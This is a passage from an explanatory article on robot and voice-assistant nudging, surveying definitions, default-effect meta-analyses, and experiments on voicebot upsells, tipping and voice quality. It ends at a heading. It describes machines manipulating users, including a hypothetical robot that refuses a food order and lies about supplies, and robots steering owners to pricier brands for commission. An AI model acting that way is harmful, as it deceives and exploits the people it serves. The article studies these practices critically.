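# Robot nudging and the ethics of manipulation in spoken human-robot interaction

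## What a robot nudge is and how the question arose

In robot nudging, a talking machine steers a person's choice but leaves them free to choose otherwise. Suppose a household robot finds the coffee running low and asks, "Shall I order the usual?" The owner says yes and gets the same brand as last month. The robot gave no command and offered no discount, but a more open question might have led the owner to pick something cheaper or buy nothing. Roboticists and ethicists began writing about such exchanges in the 2010s, and speech scientists and economists have since run experiments on them with children and adults.

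The word "nudge" comes from behavioural economics, which studies how people's decisions differ from those of a perfectly rational chooser. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of the "choice architecture" that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any options or significantly changing people's economic incentives. They add that it must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because it removes an option. The coffee order also looks like a nudge, but some parts of the definition are harder to satisfy than they seem.

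### The coffee order against the definition

Choice architecture means the order, wording and presentation of the options in front of a person. Thaler and Sunstein explain it through an imagined director of school cafeterias, who has to lay out the food somehow and finds that every layout affects what the children eat. They conclude that no design is neutral. The same is true of speech. If the robot asks "Shall I order the usual?", it puts one product forward. If it asks "What would you like?", the owner has to remember the options, and if it stays silent, the coffee runs out. A nudge that works through spoken or written wording is called a linguistic nudge. Kalashnikova, Pajak and colleagues (2022) use the term for their experiments with talking machines in *Corpus Design for Studying Linguistic Nudges in Human-Computer Spoken Interactions*.

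The requirement that a nudge predictably change behaviour is harder to apply. An owner who says yes may have wanted the usual coffee anyway, in which case the question saved some time but didn't affect the choice. To show that it does affect choices, one would have to find, over many people or many orders, that people choose the usual more often after this question than after an open one. Whether the robot's sentence is a nudge is therefore partly an empirical matter, which a transcript of a single exchange cannot settle.

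The owner must also keep all the options. Being able to reply "no, the cheaper one" is enough only if the robot can understand the reply and act on it. A robot that refuses to place an order is not nudging by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, because it takes an option away. This distinction is easy to miss. *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021), an opinion by CNPEN, France's national pilot committee for digital ethics, includes such a refusal in its passage on nudging. In its example, a machine declines to order fast food because its user has not exercised enough, and it might lie and blame the restaurant's supplies. The lie has much the same effect as the refusal, since it leaves the user believing that the option is gone.

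Financial incentives also fall outside the definition. If the robot offers ten per cent off the usual brand, a perfectly rational shopper would respond to the discount too. Thaler and Sunstein admit that the border is not perfectly sharp. Putting the sweets in an obscure corner raises the mental effort of choosing them, which is a kind of disincentive, and they count such a measure as a nudge only if the added effort is small.

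Commands are harder to classify than payments. In *Robotic Nudges* (2015), Borenstein and Arkin, an ethicist and a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describe robot nudges that range from subtle ones, such as crossed arms and a tilted head, to blunt ones, such as the words "please stop doing that". The blunt ones sound like orders, but Thaler and Sunstein themselves count a rock festival sign that told the crowd to drink more water as a nudge, because nobody had to obey it. An instruction becomes a mandate when ignoring it has a consequence, for instance when the robot reports the smoker to the landlord. Persistence also matters, because a request that the robot repeats until its owner gives in is no longer easy to avoid.

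Scholars disagree most about the border between nudges and information. Thaler and Sunstein also describe a nudge as anything that influences real people but that a perfectly rational agent would ignore. The philosopher Calboli (2022), in *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?*, points out that such an agent already knows every relevant fact, so under this definition merely repeating a known fact would be a nudge. That seems too broad, because reminding people of facts is about the most conventional thing a policymaker can do. Calboli therefore doesn't count repeated information as a nudge unless it works by exploiting a cognitive bias.

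The choice of definition affects how one interprets the experiments. The "nudges" of Kalashnikova and colleagues are short statements for or against an ecological habit, for example that an electric car costs at least 25 per cent less to maintain. These are nudges on the broad definition, but on Calboli's they look more like one-sided advice, and a person who changes their mind after hearing them may only be taking a reason into account.

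### Defaults, sludge and whose interest a nudge serves

A default, in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. The usual coffee is not a default in this sense, because an owner who ignores the robot gets no coffee. It becomes one if the robot announces, "I'll order the usual on Friday unless you stop me." For spoken exchanges, it makes sense to widen the term to include the option a person gets by agreeing, since saying "yes" takes hardly more effort than staying silent. But the wider sense obscures the fact that an owner who says yes has at least heard the question, while a silent owner may not have.

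A designer can also set no default and make the person choose, which Thaler and Sunstein call required choice. A robot could do this by asking, "Which coffee shall I order?" They think required choice is sometimes best, particularly for simple yes-or-no decisions, but observe that people often find it a nuisance and would rather have a sensible default.

Thaler and Sunstein developed these ideas to defend a policy they named libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because people can easily opt out, and paternalist because the choice architect (whoever arranges the options) steers them towards choices meant to make them better off "as judged by themselves". A robot that suggests decaffeinated coffee to an owner who has complained of sleeping badly would fit this description. A robot that suggests its manufacturer's own brand for profit would not, but it would still be nudging, because the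 definition of a nudge does not depend on motive. CNPEN's description of nudging as an inconspicuous push in a "good" direction obscures this, since taken literally it would make a bad nudge impossible.

Bad nudges are common. Thaler and Sunstein warn that choice architects "in all walks of life" have reasons to steer people towards choices that benefit the architects, and they cite cheap introductory subscriptions that automatically renew at a higher price. In *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), Thaler gave the name "sludge" to activities that are "essentially nudging for evil". The meaning then shifted, and in *Sludge Audits* (2020) Sunstein uses the word for excessive or unjustified friction, such as needless forms, long waits and confusing procedures, that keeps people from getting what they want. His definition excludes fees and bans.

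Sunstein thus separates whether a measure makes a choice easier or harder from whether it does people good or harm. The table sets some of his examples beside what a household robot might do.

| Effect on the person | Sunstein's example | A household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a good choice easier | Automatic enrolment in a good pension plan | Adds a repeat prescription to the weekly order unless the owner objects |
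| Makes a rash choice harder | "Are you sure you want to?" messages and cooling-off periods | Asks for confirmation before an expensive purchase late at night |
| Makes a harmful choice easier | Automatic enrolment in costly overdraft protection | Proposes the dearest brand, on which its maker earns a commission |
| Makes a good choice harder (sludge) | Long waits for a driving licence or a visa | Starts a subscription on a spoken "yes" but cancels it only by letter |

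Writers do not fully agree on how to use the word "sludge". Kalashnikova and colleagues write of "sludges for good", such as waiting periods, while Sunstein considers that wording but prefers to keep "sludge" for harmful frictions.

CNPEN suggests asking whether a nudge serves the developer, the user or the community. This can be very hard to tell in a conversation, because a question like "Shall I order the usual?" sounds the same whether or not somebody earns a commission on the order.

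### The machines

A social robot interacts with people through speech, gesture and other social signals. Pepper, a humanoid made by SoftBank Robotics, recurs in this literature. A smart speaker such as Google Home has a voice but no face or limbs. Both are conversational agents, which CNPEN defines as machines that interact with users in spoken or written natural language and are usually part of something larger, such as a phone or a robot. Researchers use the term inconsistently. *Nudges with conversational agents and social robots*, which reports a first experiment with schoolchildren, uses it only for the smart speaker and calls Pepper a social robot, while Kalashnikova and colleagues also apply it to the human who asks the same questions.

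Borenstein and Arkin discuss only machines with bodies, which excludes chatbots. They argue that a physical robot has a stronger presence than an app or an on-screen character, and that it can add posture, distance and touch to what it says. Calboli notes that a robot with arms can also nudge people indirectly by rearranging their surroundings, for instance by moving the biscuits to the back of the pantry. A smart speaker can act only through its voice and the devices it controls.

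A chain of components produces that voice. In the older design that CNPEN describes, one module turns sound into words, another interprets them, a third selects the next move in the dialogue, and others compose the reply and speak it. A nudge can enter at several of these points, through the decision to mention the usual brand, the phrase "the usual", or a warm tone of voice. Most of the systems CNPEN surveyed in 2021 followed strategies their developers had set in advance, so in principle someone could find the rule that produced the question about coffee.

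The speech of generative social robots, by contrast, is composed by a large language model, a neural network that has learned the patterns of language from vast collections of text. The robot may ask "Shall I order the usual?" without anyone having written that sentence or decided that the robot should prefer it to an open question. The sentence can still be a nudge, because Thaler and Sunstein require an effect on behaviour, not an intention. They also note that most human choice architects do not realise that they are choice architects. With a generative robot, however, it is harder to say who the choice architect is. CNPEN would divide responsibility, case by case, among the user, the developer, the people who select the training data and optimise the algorithms, and the manufacturer.

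### How the question arose

In 2015, Borenstein and Arkin asked whether it is ethical for designers to build companion robots that nudge their users, and if so, under what circumstances. Companion robots are meant to have long relationships with their owners, as carers or even friends. Borenstein and Arkin were considering nudges that would make people more considerate of others. They described the difficulties but left the question open. Calboli reports that in 2017 the standards association of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, set up a committee on "ethically driven nudging" by robots and other autonomous systems, but in 2022 Calboli still described the debate as "scarce, though not absent".

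Meanwhile, the Bad Nudge-Bad Robot project near Paris had begun to collect data. It brought together two teams. One, led by Laurence Devillers, studied the emotional and social side of spoken interaction at LIMSI, a computer science laboratory of the French research organisation CNRS. Its members included Ioana Vasilescu and Gilles Adda. The other was the digital economy team of RITM, an economics laboratory at what was then Université Paris-Sud and is now part of Paris-Saclay, with Grazia Cecere, Fabrice Le Guel and Serge Pajak. The teams said on RITM's *Bad Nudge-Bad Robot* page that they undertook the project because devices like Google Home could become a means of influencing people and were "neither regulated nor evaluated and very obscure".

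The collaboration brought together speech scientists, who know how to record a conversation and detect emotion in a voice, and economists, who know how to set up a choice so that they can measure changes in what people choose. Calboli dates the launch to 2020, but the collaboration must be older. *HUman-MAchine Affective INteraction & Ethics*, the French National Research Agency's (ANR) summary of a research chair that Devillers went on to hold, places the team's first trial in an elementary school in June 2019.

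That chair, HUMAAINE, began in August 2020 with 595,084 euros in funding for four years, and the nudge experiments continued under it. RITM's *HUman-MAchine Affective INteraction & Ethics* page lists Théo Marquis with Le Guel and Pajak among the economists and no longer names Cecere. The Collège des Bernardins, a Paris research centre with a faculty of theology, became a partner and brought philosophers and theologians into the discussion. It also supplied the rooms and many of the volunteers for a first study of adults in December 2021. *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans* (Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers, 2024) later reported on 16 hours of recorded conversation.

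The group's aims are in tension. RITM describes the purpose as developing tools to evaluate nudges, and the chair's summary mentions protecting vulnerable people and designing ethical systems. But the paper on the school experiment presents its detection of children's emotional states as a step towards an automatic nudging system "that adapts to the user". A tool that measures how someone responds to a nudge could also help make the next one more effective.

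### Three separate questions

Discussions of robot nudging often conflate whether machines can nudge, how strongly they do it, and whether it is permissible. There is little doubt that machines can nudge. Thaler's own example of a nudge is a phone's navigation app, which proposes a route that the driver is free to ignore, and the definition does not require the nudger to have a mind.

The measured strength of a robot's nudge depends on who was listening, what they had to choose and what the nudge was compared with. A robot's suggestion may have a large effect compared with no suggestion, but no effect compared with the same words spoken by a human. The ANR summary reports that in the 2019 trial a machine was "more efficient at nudging than adults". That comparison is based on young children at one school.

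Borenstein and Arkin point out that, in design generally, a method's effectiveness does not show that anyone should use it. A strong effect does not show that a nudge is wrong, either. Navigation apps steer drivers very effectively and few people mind, whereas a robot that shifts only one coffee order in a hundred towards its maker's brand may still be unjust to its owner. Evidence that children follow a robot therefore shows that the robot should not influence them only when combined with a further premise about whose interests it serves or how it influences them.

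## How defaults and spoken suggestions change choices

People tend to keep an option already selected for them. Psychologists usually give three reasons: keeping the option saves effort, it looks like a recommendation, and people judge the alternatives against it. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call these ease, endorsement and endowment. All three can apply when a household robot asks "Shall I order the usual?"

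### Why people keep the default

Saying "yes" to the robot takes a second. An owner who wants something else has to remember another brand, ask what it costs and perhaps correct the robot if it mishears the name. Many people in this position don't compare the options and only check whether the proposed one is good enough. If people accept defaults to save effort, more of them should keep the default as switching gets harder. Chile made opting out of organ donation harder. People could once do it by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement.

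The second explanation is that people take a default as advice from whoever set it. An employee whose company enrols everyone in a pension plan may reasonably infer that the company thinks the plan is sensible. This effect depends on trust, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the person who set them. With a robot, the owner must also work out whose advice it is. "The usual" may reflect the owner's own habits or the manufacturer's contract with a coffee company. An owner who learns about the contract has less reason to treat the robot's question as advice, although saying yes is as easy as before.

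The third explanation relies on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Suppose an owner thinks the better taste of the usual coffee is worth £1.50 a bag, and a cheaper brand would save £2. Without loss aversion, the owner would switch. But if the usual coffee is the starting point, giving up its taste is a loss, and an owner who gives losses double weight will count it as £3 and stay. Another owner with the same tastes who has always bought the cheaper brand will keep buying it, because the extra £2 is now the loss and counts as £4. The same preferences therefore lead to different purchases depending on which coffee the robot treats as normal.

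### A worked example

To illustrate how much a default can change choices, suppose that 30 per cent of customers prefer an upgrade. Suppose also that 40 per cent of customers accept whatever the robot proposes, regardless of what they prefer, and the other 60 per cent choose what they prefer.

If the robot proposes the basic option, only customers who choose for themselves can get the upgrade. They make up 60 per cent of customers, and 30 per cent of them want it, so the upgrade's share is 0.60 × 0.30, or 18 per cent. If the robot proposes the upgrade, the 40 per cent who go along with its suggestion also get it, which raises the share to 58 per cent without any change in customers' preferences.

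The gap between the two results is 40 percentage points, which is the share of customers who go along with the default. This would hold even if those customers had unusual tastes, because only their purchases depend on the default. Their tastes do affect how many people end up with the wrong option. If they are typical, making the upgrade the default would give 28 per cent of all customers an upgrade when they would have preferred the basic option. Making the basic option the default would deprive 12 per cent of an upgrade they wanted. A choice architect who wanted the fewest mistakes would propose the basic option, and a seller with a better margin on the upgrade would propose the upgrade.

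Some real customers resist being steered and pick the other option out of suspicion, which shrinks the gap and could reverse it. Others go along only when they roughly like what the robot proposes. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-regulation, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the nudged option. To the extent that this is true of defaults, fewer than 28 per cent would end up with an upgrade they didn't want.

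### How large default effects are

In a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets on defaults, covering 73,675 people. Each study compared an opt-out choice, in which people got the option unless they declined it, with an opt-in choice, in which they had to ask for it. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. This measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread within them, so that studies of different choices, such as pensions and light bulbs, can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

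In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, switching from opt-in to opt-out raised the share of people who took the option by 27 percentage points on average. In terms of the worked example, about 27 people in 100 accepted whichever option was the default on the form.

The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default significantly reduced the choice of the option it was supposed to promote. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and apparently smaller ones on environmental choices. A robot that sells coffee would therefore be using defaults where they have worked best, although none of this evidence is specifically about speech.

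To find out which of the three explanations matters most, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's default was likely to suggest a recommendation, save effort or look like the status quo. Defaults that looked like recommendations or like the status quo had larger effects. Saved effort made no detectable difference, but the test was weak. The coders were guessing what participants thought, and hardly any of the studies varied the effort of switching as much as Chile did with its notaries.

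### Do nudges work at all?

The evidence for nudges in general is more contested. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz et al., 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found a small to medium average effect of 0.43. Later that year, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš et al., 2022) reanalysed the data and found an average of 0.04.

The difference comes from publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish studies in which a nudge worked, so the average effect across published studies will be too high. Because nobody knows exactly how many studies that found no effect are missing, Maier and colleagues fitted several models of how publication might have distorted the record and gave most weight to those that best predicted the published results. They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses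 that there is and isn't an average effect. A factor of 1 means that the data favour neither.

| Type of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction | Bayes factor in favour of no average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 33.84 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 9.05 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 1.12 |

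"No evidence" in the reanalysis's title means that the data on nudging as a whole are inconclusive, with a Bayes factor close to 1. There is evidence against an average effect only for information and assistance nudges. For structural nudges, which include defaults, the corrected average could plausibly lie anywhere from zero to 0.43. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for structural nudges rose to 0.23 and the evidence weakly favoured an effect.

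Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their collection of studies for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. Adding the eight studies they estimated to be missing raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary as much as theirs did. Defaults thus remain the best-supported kind of nudge, but the average of 0.68 is not a reliable estimate of any particular default's effect.

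Other critics think an average, corrected or not, is the wrong thing to calculate. The blog Data Colada objected to the 0.43 because it combines studies that have too little in common. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) illustrates the problem with one of the pooled studies, in which cafeteria customers ate more on days when portions were larger. The effect was recorded as 3.08, which is enormous, because everyone who cleared the plate had the same score, leaving very little spread to divide the difference by. When the researchers counted calories over the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

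Replication Index also disputes the correction. The models assume that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. If the middle of that curve is near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive. Under the models, this gap exists because researchers hid a large number of backfiring nudges. Alternatively, few nudges may backfire, while most have tiny positive effects and some have large ones. The published data can't distinguish between these explanations. Even under the models' assumptions, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

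This is a fair criticism of how people have used the near-zero average, though Maier and colleagues said that some nudges might be effective even when the average effect is zero. It doesn't make the original 0.43 a good forecast, because a designer who picks a nudge from the literature still doesn't know whether it is one of the effective ones.

One way to avoid publication bias is to include all trials, whatever their results. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained all 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, which test nudges for government bodies. Nudges raised take-up of the desired action by 1.4 percentage points in these trials, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. The percentages the paper reports imply that participation rose from about 17.5 to 19 per cent in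 the government trials and from about 26 to 35 per cent in the academic ones.

They attribute about 70 per cent of the difference to selective publication. Small academic studies made this worse because only a large effect could reach statistical significance in them. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges. Since both samples mix many kinds of nudge, neither figure estimates the effect of defaults alone. An effect of 1.4 points is not negligible when a company can apply it to millions of orders at almost no cost.

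*Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, most of them of low quality, in which the average effect again became indistinguishable from zero after correction. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title after a similar correction. These findings are a reason for caution about the ecological nudges that the Paris-Saclay teams gave the robot Pepper to speak. On present evidence, we can't assume that a talking machine can steer people just because it uses a technique from the nudging literature, so researchers need to test each spoken nudge on the specific choice it is meant to influence.

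### Six kinds of nudge in a robot's mouth

Defaults are only one nudging technique. *23 Ways to Nudge* (Caraban, Karapanos and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on nudging through technology and sorts 23 mechanisms into six categories. Most of the material concerns screens, but each category has a spoken equivalent.

| Category | How it works | What a household robot might say |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitate | Reduces the effort of choosing one option | "Shall I order the usual?" |
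| Confront | Interrupts an action and raises a doubt about it | "That would be your third takeaway this week. Do you still want it?" |
| Deceive | Distorts how the options look or feel | "The small bag is £5, the medium is £7.90 and the large is £8." |
| Social influence | Appeals to what other people do or expect | "Most people in this building have switched to refills." |
| Fear | Evokes loss or uncertainty | "There are only two bags left at this price." |
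| Reinforce | Keeps a behaviour in the person's mind | "You're about to go out. You wanted to walk today." |

The deceptive example counts as deceptive even though every price in it may be true, because "deceive" in this scheme covers tricks of presentation as well as false statements. Hardly anyone would pay £7.90 for the medium bag when the large one costs ten pence more. The medium bag is a decoy, meant to make the large one look like a bargain.

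The categories also overlap more in speech than on a screen. "Shall I order the usual?" facilitates a choice, but an owner may also hear it as a recommendation and feel some social pressure to agree. If there really are only two bags left, the warning may count as information rather than a nudge. Whether it is wrong to exploit a bias, as the decoy does, is a separate question.

### What speech changes

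A shopper who sees five coffees on a screen can compare their prices in any order. A robot has to read the coffees out one at a time, so the listener must remember the earlier options while hearing the later ones. Because few owners will sit through five descriptions, the robot has to select one or two to mention. A shopper can scroll to an option at the bottom of a web page, but an owner may never learn of an option that the robot leaves out.

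Speech also puts some pressure on the listener to answer quickly. People normally reply to a spoken question within a moment or two, whereas they can take as long as they like over a web page. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments on decision time. Defaults that favoured the desired action had a bigger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. If the result carries over to conversation, a spoken default should be stronger than the same default in writing, and a robot that says "take your time" should weaken it.

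The third difference is that the options come from something that seems social. A robot that politely asks whether its owner would like to leave a tip is harder to ignore than a box on a form, at least for people who treat it somewhat like a person. Memory and social pressure could each explain why people choose differently when a machine talks to them. Shopping experiments have supported both explanations, each for different kinds of purchase.

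### Voicebots and expensive upgrades

In *Splurging with Alexa*, Park, Han and Sela (2026) report eleven studies of "voicebots", their term for assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant. They tested whether people who shop by voice are more likely to pay extra for a better version of a product.

In one experiment, students received $3 (25 Hong Kong dollars at a second laboratory) to spend or keep. A voicebot told half of them that they could buy a medium coffee for $1.50 or upgrade to a coffee and doughnut for $2.75. The other half read the same words on a web page. Among those who heard the offer, 74 per cent chose the upgrade, compared with 60 per cent of those who read it. Seven more experiments compared voicebots with other ways of making the same kind of offer.

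| Upgrade | Participants | Chose it with a voicebot | Chose it otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snack with a coffee | 171 | 74.1% | 60.0% (web page) |
| Faster delivery | 191 | 44.4% | 30.0% (web page) |
| Better stadium seat | 175 | 74.0% | 20.4% (web page) |
| Faster delivery of an iPad | 218 | 51.9% | 23.8% (text chatbot), 23.2% (web page) |
| Luxury box of chocolates | 234 | 51.5% | 35.0% (web page) |
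| Faster delivery of headphones | 216 | 34.3% | 22.2% (web page) |
| Faster delivery of earphones | 115 | 62.9% | 39.5% (human agent), 35.7% (human "trainee") |
| Upgrade offered by Alexa | 191 | 45.3% | 19.6% (human agent), 26.3% (web page) |

Some of these differences are barely statistically significant, and the one for coffee falls just short. The difference for stadium seats is much clearer than the rest. But the voicebot came out ahead in all eight experiments, which is hard to explain by chance.

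The result matters for robot nudging because it occurred without any attempt to persuade. In the coffee experiment, the voicebot described two options and asked which one the participant would like. It offered no default and made no explicit recommendation, but people who heard it still chose the more expensive option more often than those who read the identical text.

Park and colleagues think that listeners lose track of the price. A benefit such as "front-row seat" sounds attractive straight away. To judge the cost, a shopper has to remember two numbers, subtract one from the other and decide whether the seat is worth the difference. That takes attention, which following a voicebot also uses up.

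They tested this with the chocolates. Alexa offered a standard box for $20.99 or a luxury one, reduced from $36.99 to $34.99, with flavours such as strawberry mousse and key lime. Participants then answered multiple-choice questions about the prices and flavours. On prices, listeners averaged 1.35 correct answers and readers 2.47, while both groups averaged 1.51 on flavours. Listeners had taken in the benefits as well as readers had, but missed much of the cost. In the headphone experiment, voicebot users also thought the gap between the two delivery charges was smaller, rating it 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 59 among readers.

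Two further tests fit this explanation. When Park and colleagues limited everyone's capacity for analytical thinking, the difference between the voicebot and the web page disappeared, as expected if the voicebot works by taking up that capacity. In the other test, people who heard the offer and answered with a keyboard or mouse still upgraded more often, but people who read the offer and answered aloud did not.

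Customers upgraded less often when research assistants read them the voicebot's script over an audio call than when they dealt with the voicebot itself. This counts against the idea that people upgrade because a social presence makes it awkward to choose the cheap option, since a live human is surely more of a social presence than Alexa. It also makes the order of the options a less likely explanation. Listeners tend to remember best what they heard last, and the upgrade comes last in the scripts that Park and colleagues quote, but the research assistants' customers heard the options in that order too.

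Park and colleagues suggest that a human voice is easier to follow than a voicebot using the same words because people brace themselves for misunderstandings when they talk to a voicebot. In a survey of 100 consumers, respondents agreed on balance that talking to voice assistants is more taxing than everyday conversation. The explanation is plausible, but this part of the evidence is weaker than the rest because the two experiments with human agents had only 115 and 191 participants split among three groups.

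The remaining study used the records of a video-on-demand company. Among 15,585 households that acquired a voicebot for their television, average spending was 10 per cent higher in the six months afterwards than in the six months before. They rented slightly fewer films, but the films they rented cost 22 per cent more on average. Park and colleagues acknowledge that other changes in these households could have contributed, since the voicebots weren't assigned at random. The figures still suggest that the effect isn't confined to students in a laboratory.

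This effect may not last, however. The voicebots in these studies followed fairly rigid scripts, and Park and colleagues expect that smoother conversation could reduce the mental effort. Familiarity alone doesn't seem to help, since in a further study that they mention only briefly, people with more experience of voicebots showed a stronger tendency to upgrade. If the cause is that listeners lose track of prices, an easy remedy to try is having the robot say "nine dollars more" so that they don't have to subtract. Park and colleagues instead advise companies that vivid descriptions of benefits may work better in voice shopping than price comparisons do.

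### Tipping and giving

Voice assistants also seem to make shoppers more generous. The Marketing Science Institute's *Does Alexa Make Humans More Humane?* (2022) summarises five experiments by Iman Paul, Smaraki Mohanty and Samuel Bond. In the first, participants imagined ordering food from a restaurant, either through a voice assistant named Erica or on the restaurant's website. At the end, Erica said, "Hope you enjoy your food! Would you like to add a tip?" People who heard this were more likely to tip than people who read the same message.

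In other experiments, shoppers who used a voice assistant were more willing to round up a grocery bill for charity, buy a more expensive brand linked to a good cause and donate part of their participation payment to a food charity. Paul, Mohanty and Bond attribute this to social presence, the sense of dealing with somebody. Erica's customers reported more of it and were somewhat more conscious of what people are expected to do. A reminder that Christmas was coming narrowed the gap between the assistant and the website, apparently because it made the website's customers more conscious of the norm of giving too. A later paper, *The role of voice-enabled smart devices in promoting prosocial shopping behavior* (2026), makes the same argument from four studies.

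This explanation is hard to reconcile with the one for upgrades. Park and colleagues found that a human voice did not encourage upgrades and concluded that social presence wasn't responsible. Perhaps both teams are right, because there is a strong social norm about tipping and none about express delivery. But tips and charitable brands also cost shoppers more, and shoppers who notice prices less when they listen might give more for that reason alone. The experiments in MSI's summary compare the assistant with a website, not a human cashier. Adding a cashier would help separate the two explanations. If social presence is the cause, people should tip at least as readily when a human asks, but if inattention to prices is the cause, they should tip less. MSI's summary gives no effect sizes, so it is evidence of the effect's direction, not its strength.

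The upgrade benefits the seller and the donation benefits a charity, but in both sets of results people spent more because a machine spoke to them. A shopper who rounds up a bill may regret it as much as one who paid for faster delivery.

### The sound of the voice

A robot can also favour an option through the sound of its voice. *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024) compared three synthetic male voices. One was Joey, an older type of Amazon voice that joins snippets of recorded speech. The other two were generated by neural networks and sounded more natural. Fifty listeners found both neural voices easier to understand, more enjoyable and better suited to suggesting meals than Joey.

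Another 101 people then chose between pairs of meals. For 73 of them, Joey described one meal in each pair and a neural voice described the other. The remaining 28 heard Joey describe both meals. The researchers varied which meal got which voice, so that a tastier dish could not explain the result. Those who heard both voices chose the meal described by the neural voice more often than expected by chance, a small to medium effect.

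Afterwards participants rated seven possible influences on their choice, such as the ingredients and their past experience of similar dishes. They rated the way the assistant presented the meal lowest. Dubiel and colleagues infer that people may underestimate the influence of a voice. The evidence is only suggestive, because the rating for presentation was significantly lower than the ratings for only three of the other six influences. Participants who had heard a neural voice also rated presentation as more important than those who had heard only Joey, so they may have been partly aware of the voice's influence.

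It is also unclear which quality of the voice made the difference. Joey spoke about 100 words a minute, while the neural voices spoke 150 and 180 and varied much more in pitch. People may have liked the natural voices, or they may have had trouble staying interested in a slow one. A more natural voice isn't always an advantage. Dubiel and colleagues cite another experiment in which listeners trusted an older synthetic voice more than a neural one.

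A household robot normally has one voice, so the experiment applies most directly to assistants that hand customers over to other services that have their own voices. Dubiel and colleagues imagine a company that sells subscriptions in an attractive voice and passes anyone who wants to cancel to a less attractive one. That would be a mild form of sludge that is hard for a customer to prove. They also think a robot with a single voice could produce a similar effect by slightly degrading the sound while it describes one option, but they did not test this.

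### What came earlier in the conversation

A robot may ask someone about coffee after ten minutes of other talk. In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) tested whether a demanding conversation makes people more likely to stick with the status quo in a later choice. They recruited 756 people online to chat with a bot in writing. Before the choice, half answered simple yes-or-no questions. The other half compared properties or services using mental arithmetic, such as working out the size of a third house from the sizes of the first two, and had to remember the results.

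Each person then made one of three hypothetical decisions adapted from experiments by the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser. One was how to divide a road-safety budget between cars and highways. The bot told some people that a 60/40 split was the current one, and told others that it would be a change from an equal split. After the simple conversation, 39 per cent chose 60/40 when it was the status quo and 10 per cent when it was the change. After the demanding conversation, the figures were 54 and 17 per cent.

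Participants showed no significant preference for the status quo in the other two decisions, about investments and university jobs, after either kind of conversation. In the original research, participants had shown a very strong preference for the status quo in the job decision. Pilli and Nallur suggest that their own participants, who were mostly British, had no particular feelings about the American coasts where the imaginary universities were located.

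The effect was somewhat larger after the demanding conversation in all three decisions, and Pilli and Nallur take this as a sign that mental effort strengthens the bias. But the increases are small compared with the uncertainty. For the budget, the standardised effect went from 0.72 to 0.80, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect a difference of that size. It does establish that a chatbot can reproduce a status quo effect in at least one decision just by describing one option as the way things already are.

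## How behavioural economists measure a machine's influence

When a robot asks its owner whether they want the usual coffee, one "yes" doesn't show whether the question changed the owner's choice, and asking the owner isn't a reliable way to find out. The owner may sincerely believe they wanted the usual all along, and a polite participant in an experiment may praise a robot's arguments and then ignore them. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) had a Pepper robot advise 12 people on three decisions each. One participant said afterwards that the robot wasn't persuasive at all, but had followed its suggestion every time.

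Behavioural economists set up a choice, record what people do, and compare groups that differ only in what they heard. Feelings also matter, but they need a separate measure because a robot could influence people who find it annoying and fail to influence people who like it. Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, recorded people's choices in a game with a persuasive robot and separately measured their trust and their reactance, the resentment people feel when someone tries to limit their freedom to choose.

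The simplest measure is whether people do what the machine asks. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) built a modular robot so that they could change only its height, then had it ask participants to volunteer for a tedious task. Agreeing to do such a task is better evidence of influence than a high score on a questionnaire. But a yes-or-no answer is a crude measure, and much of this research uses choices about how much rather than whether.

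### The dictator game

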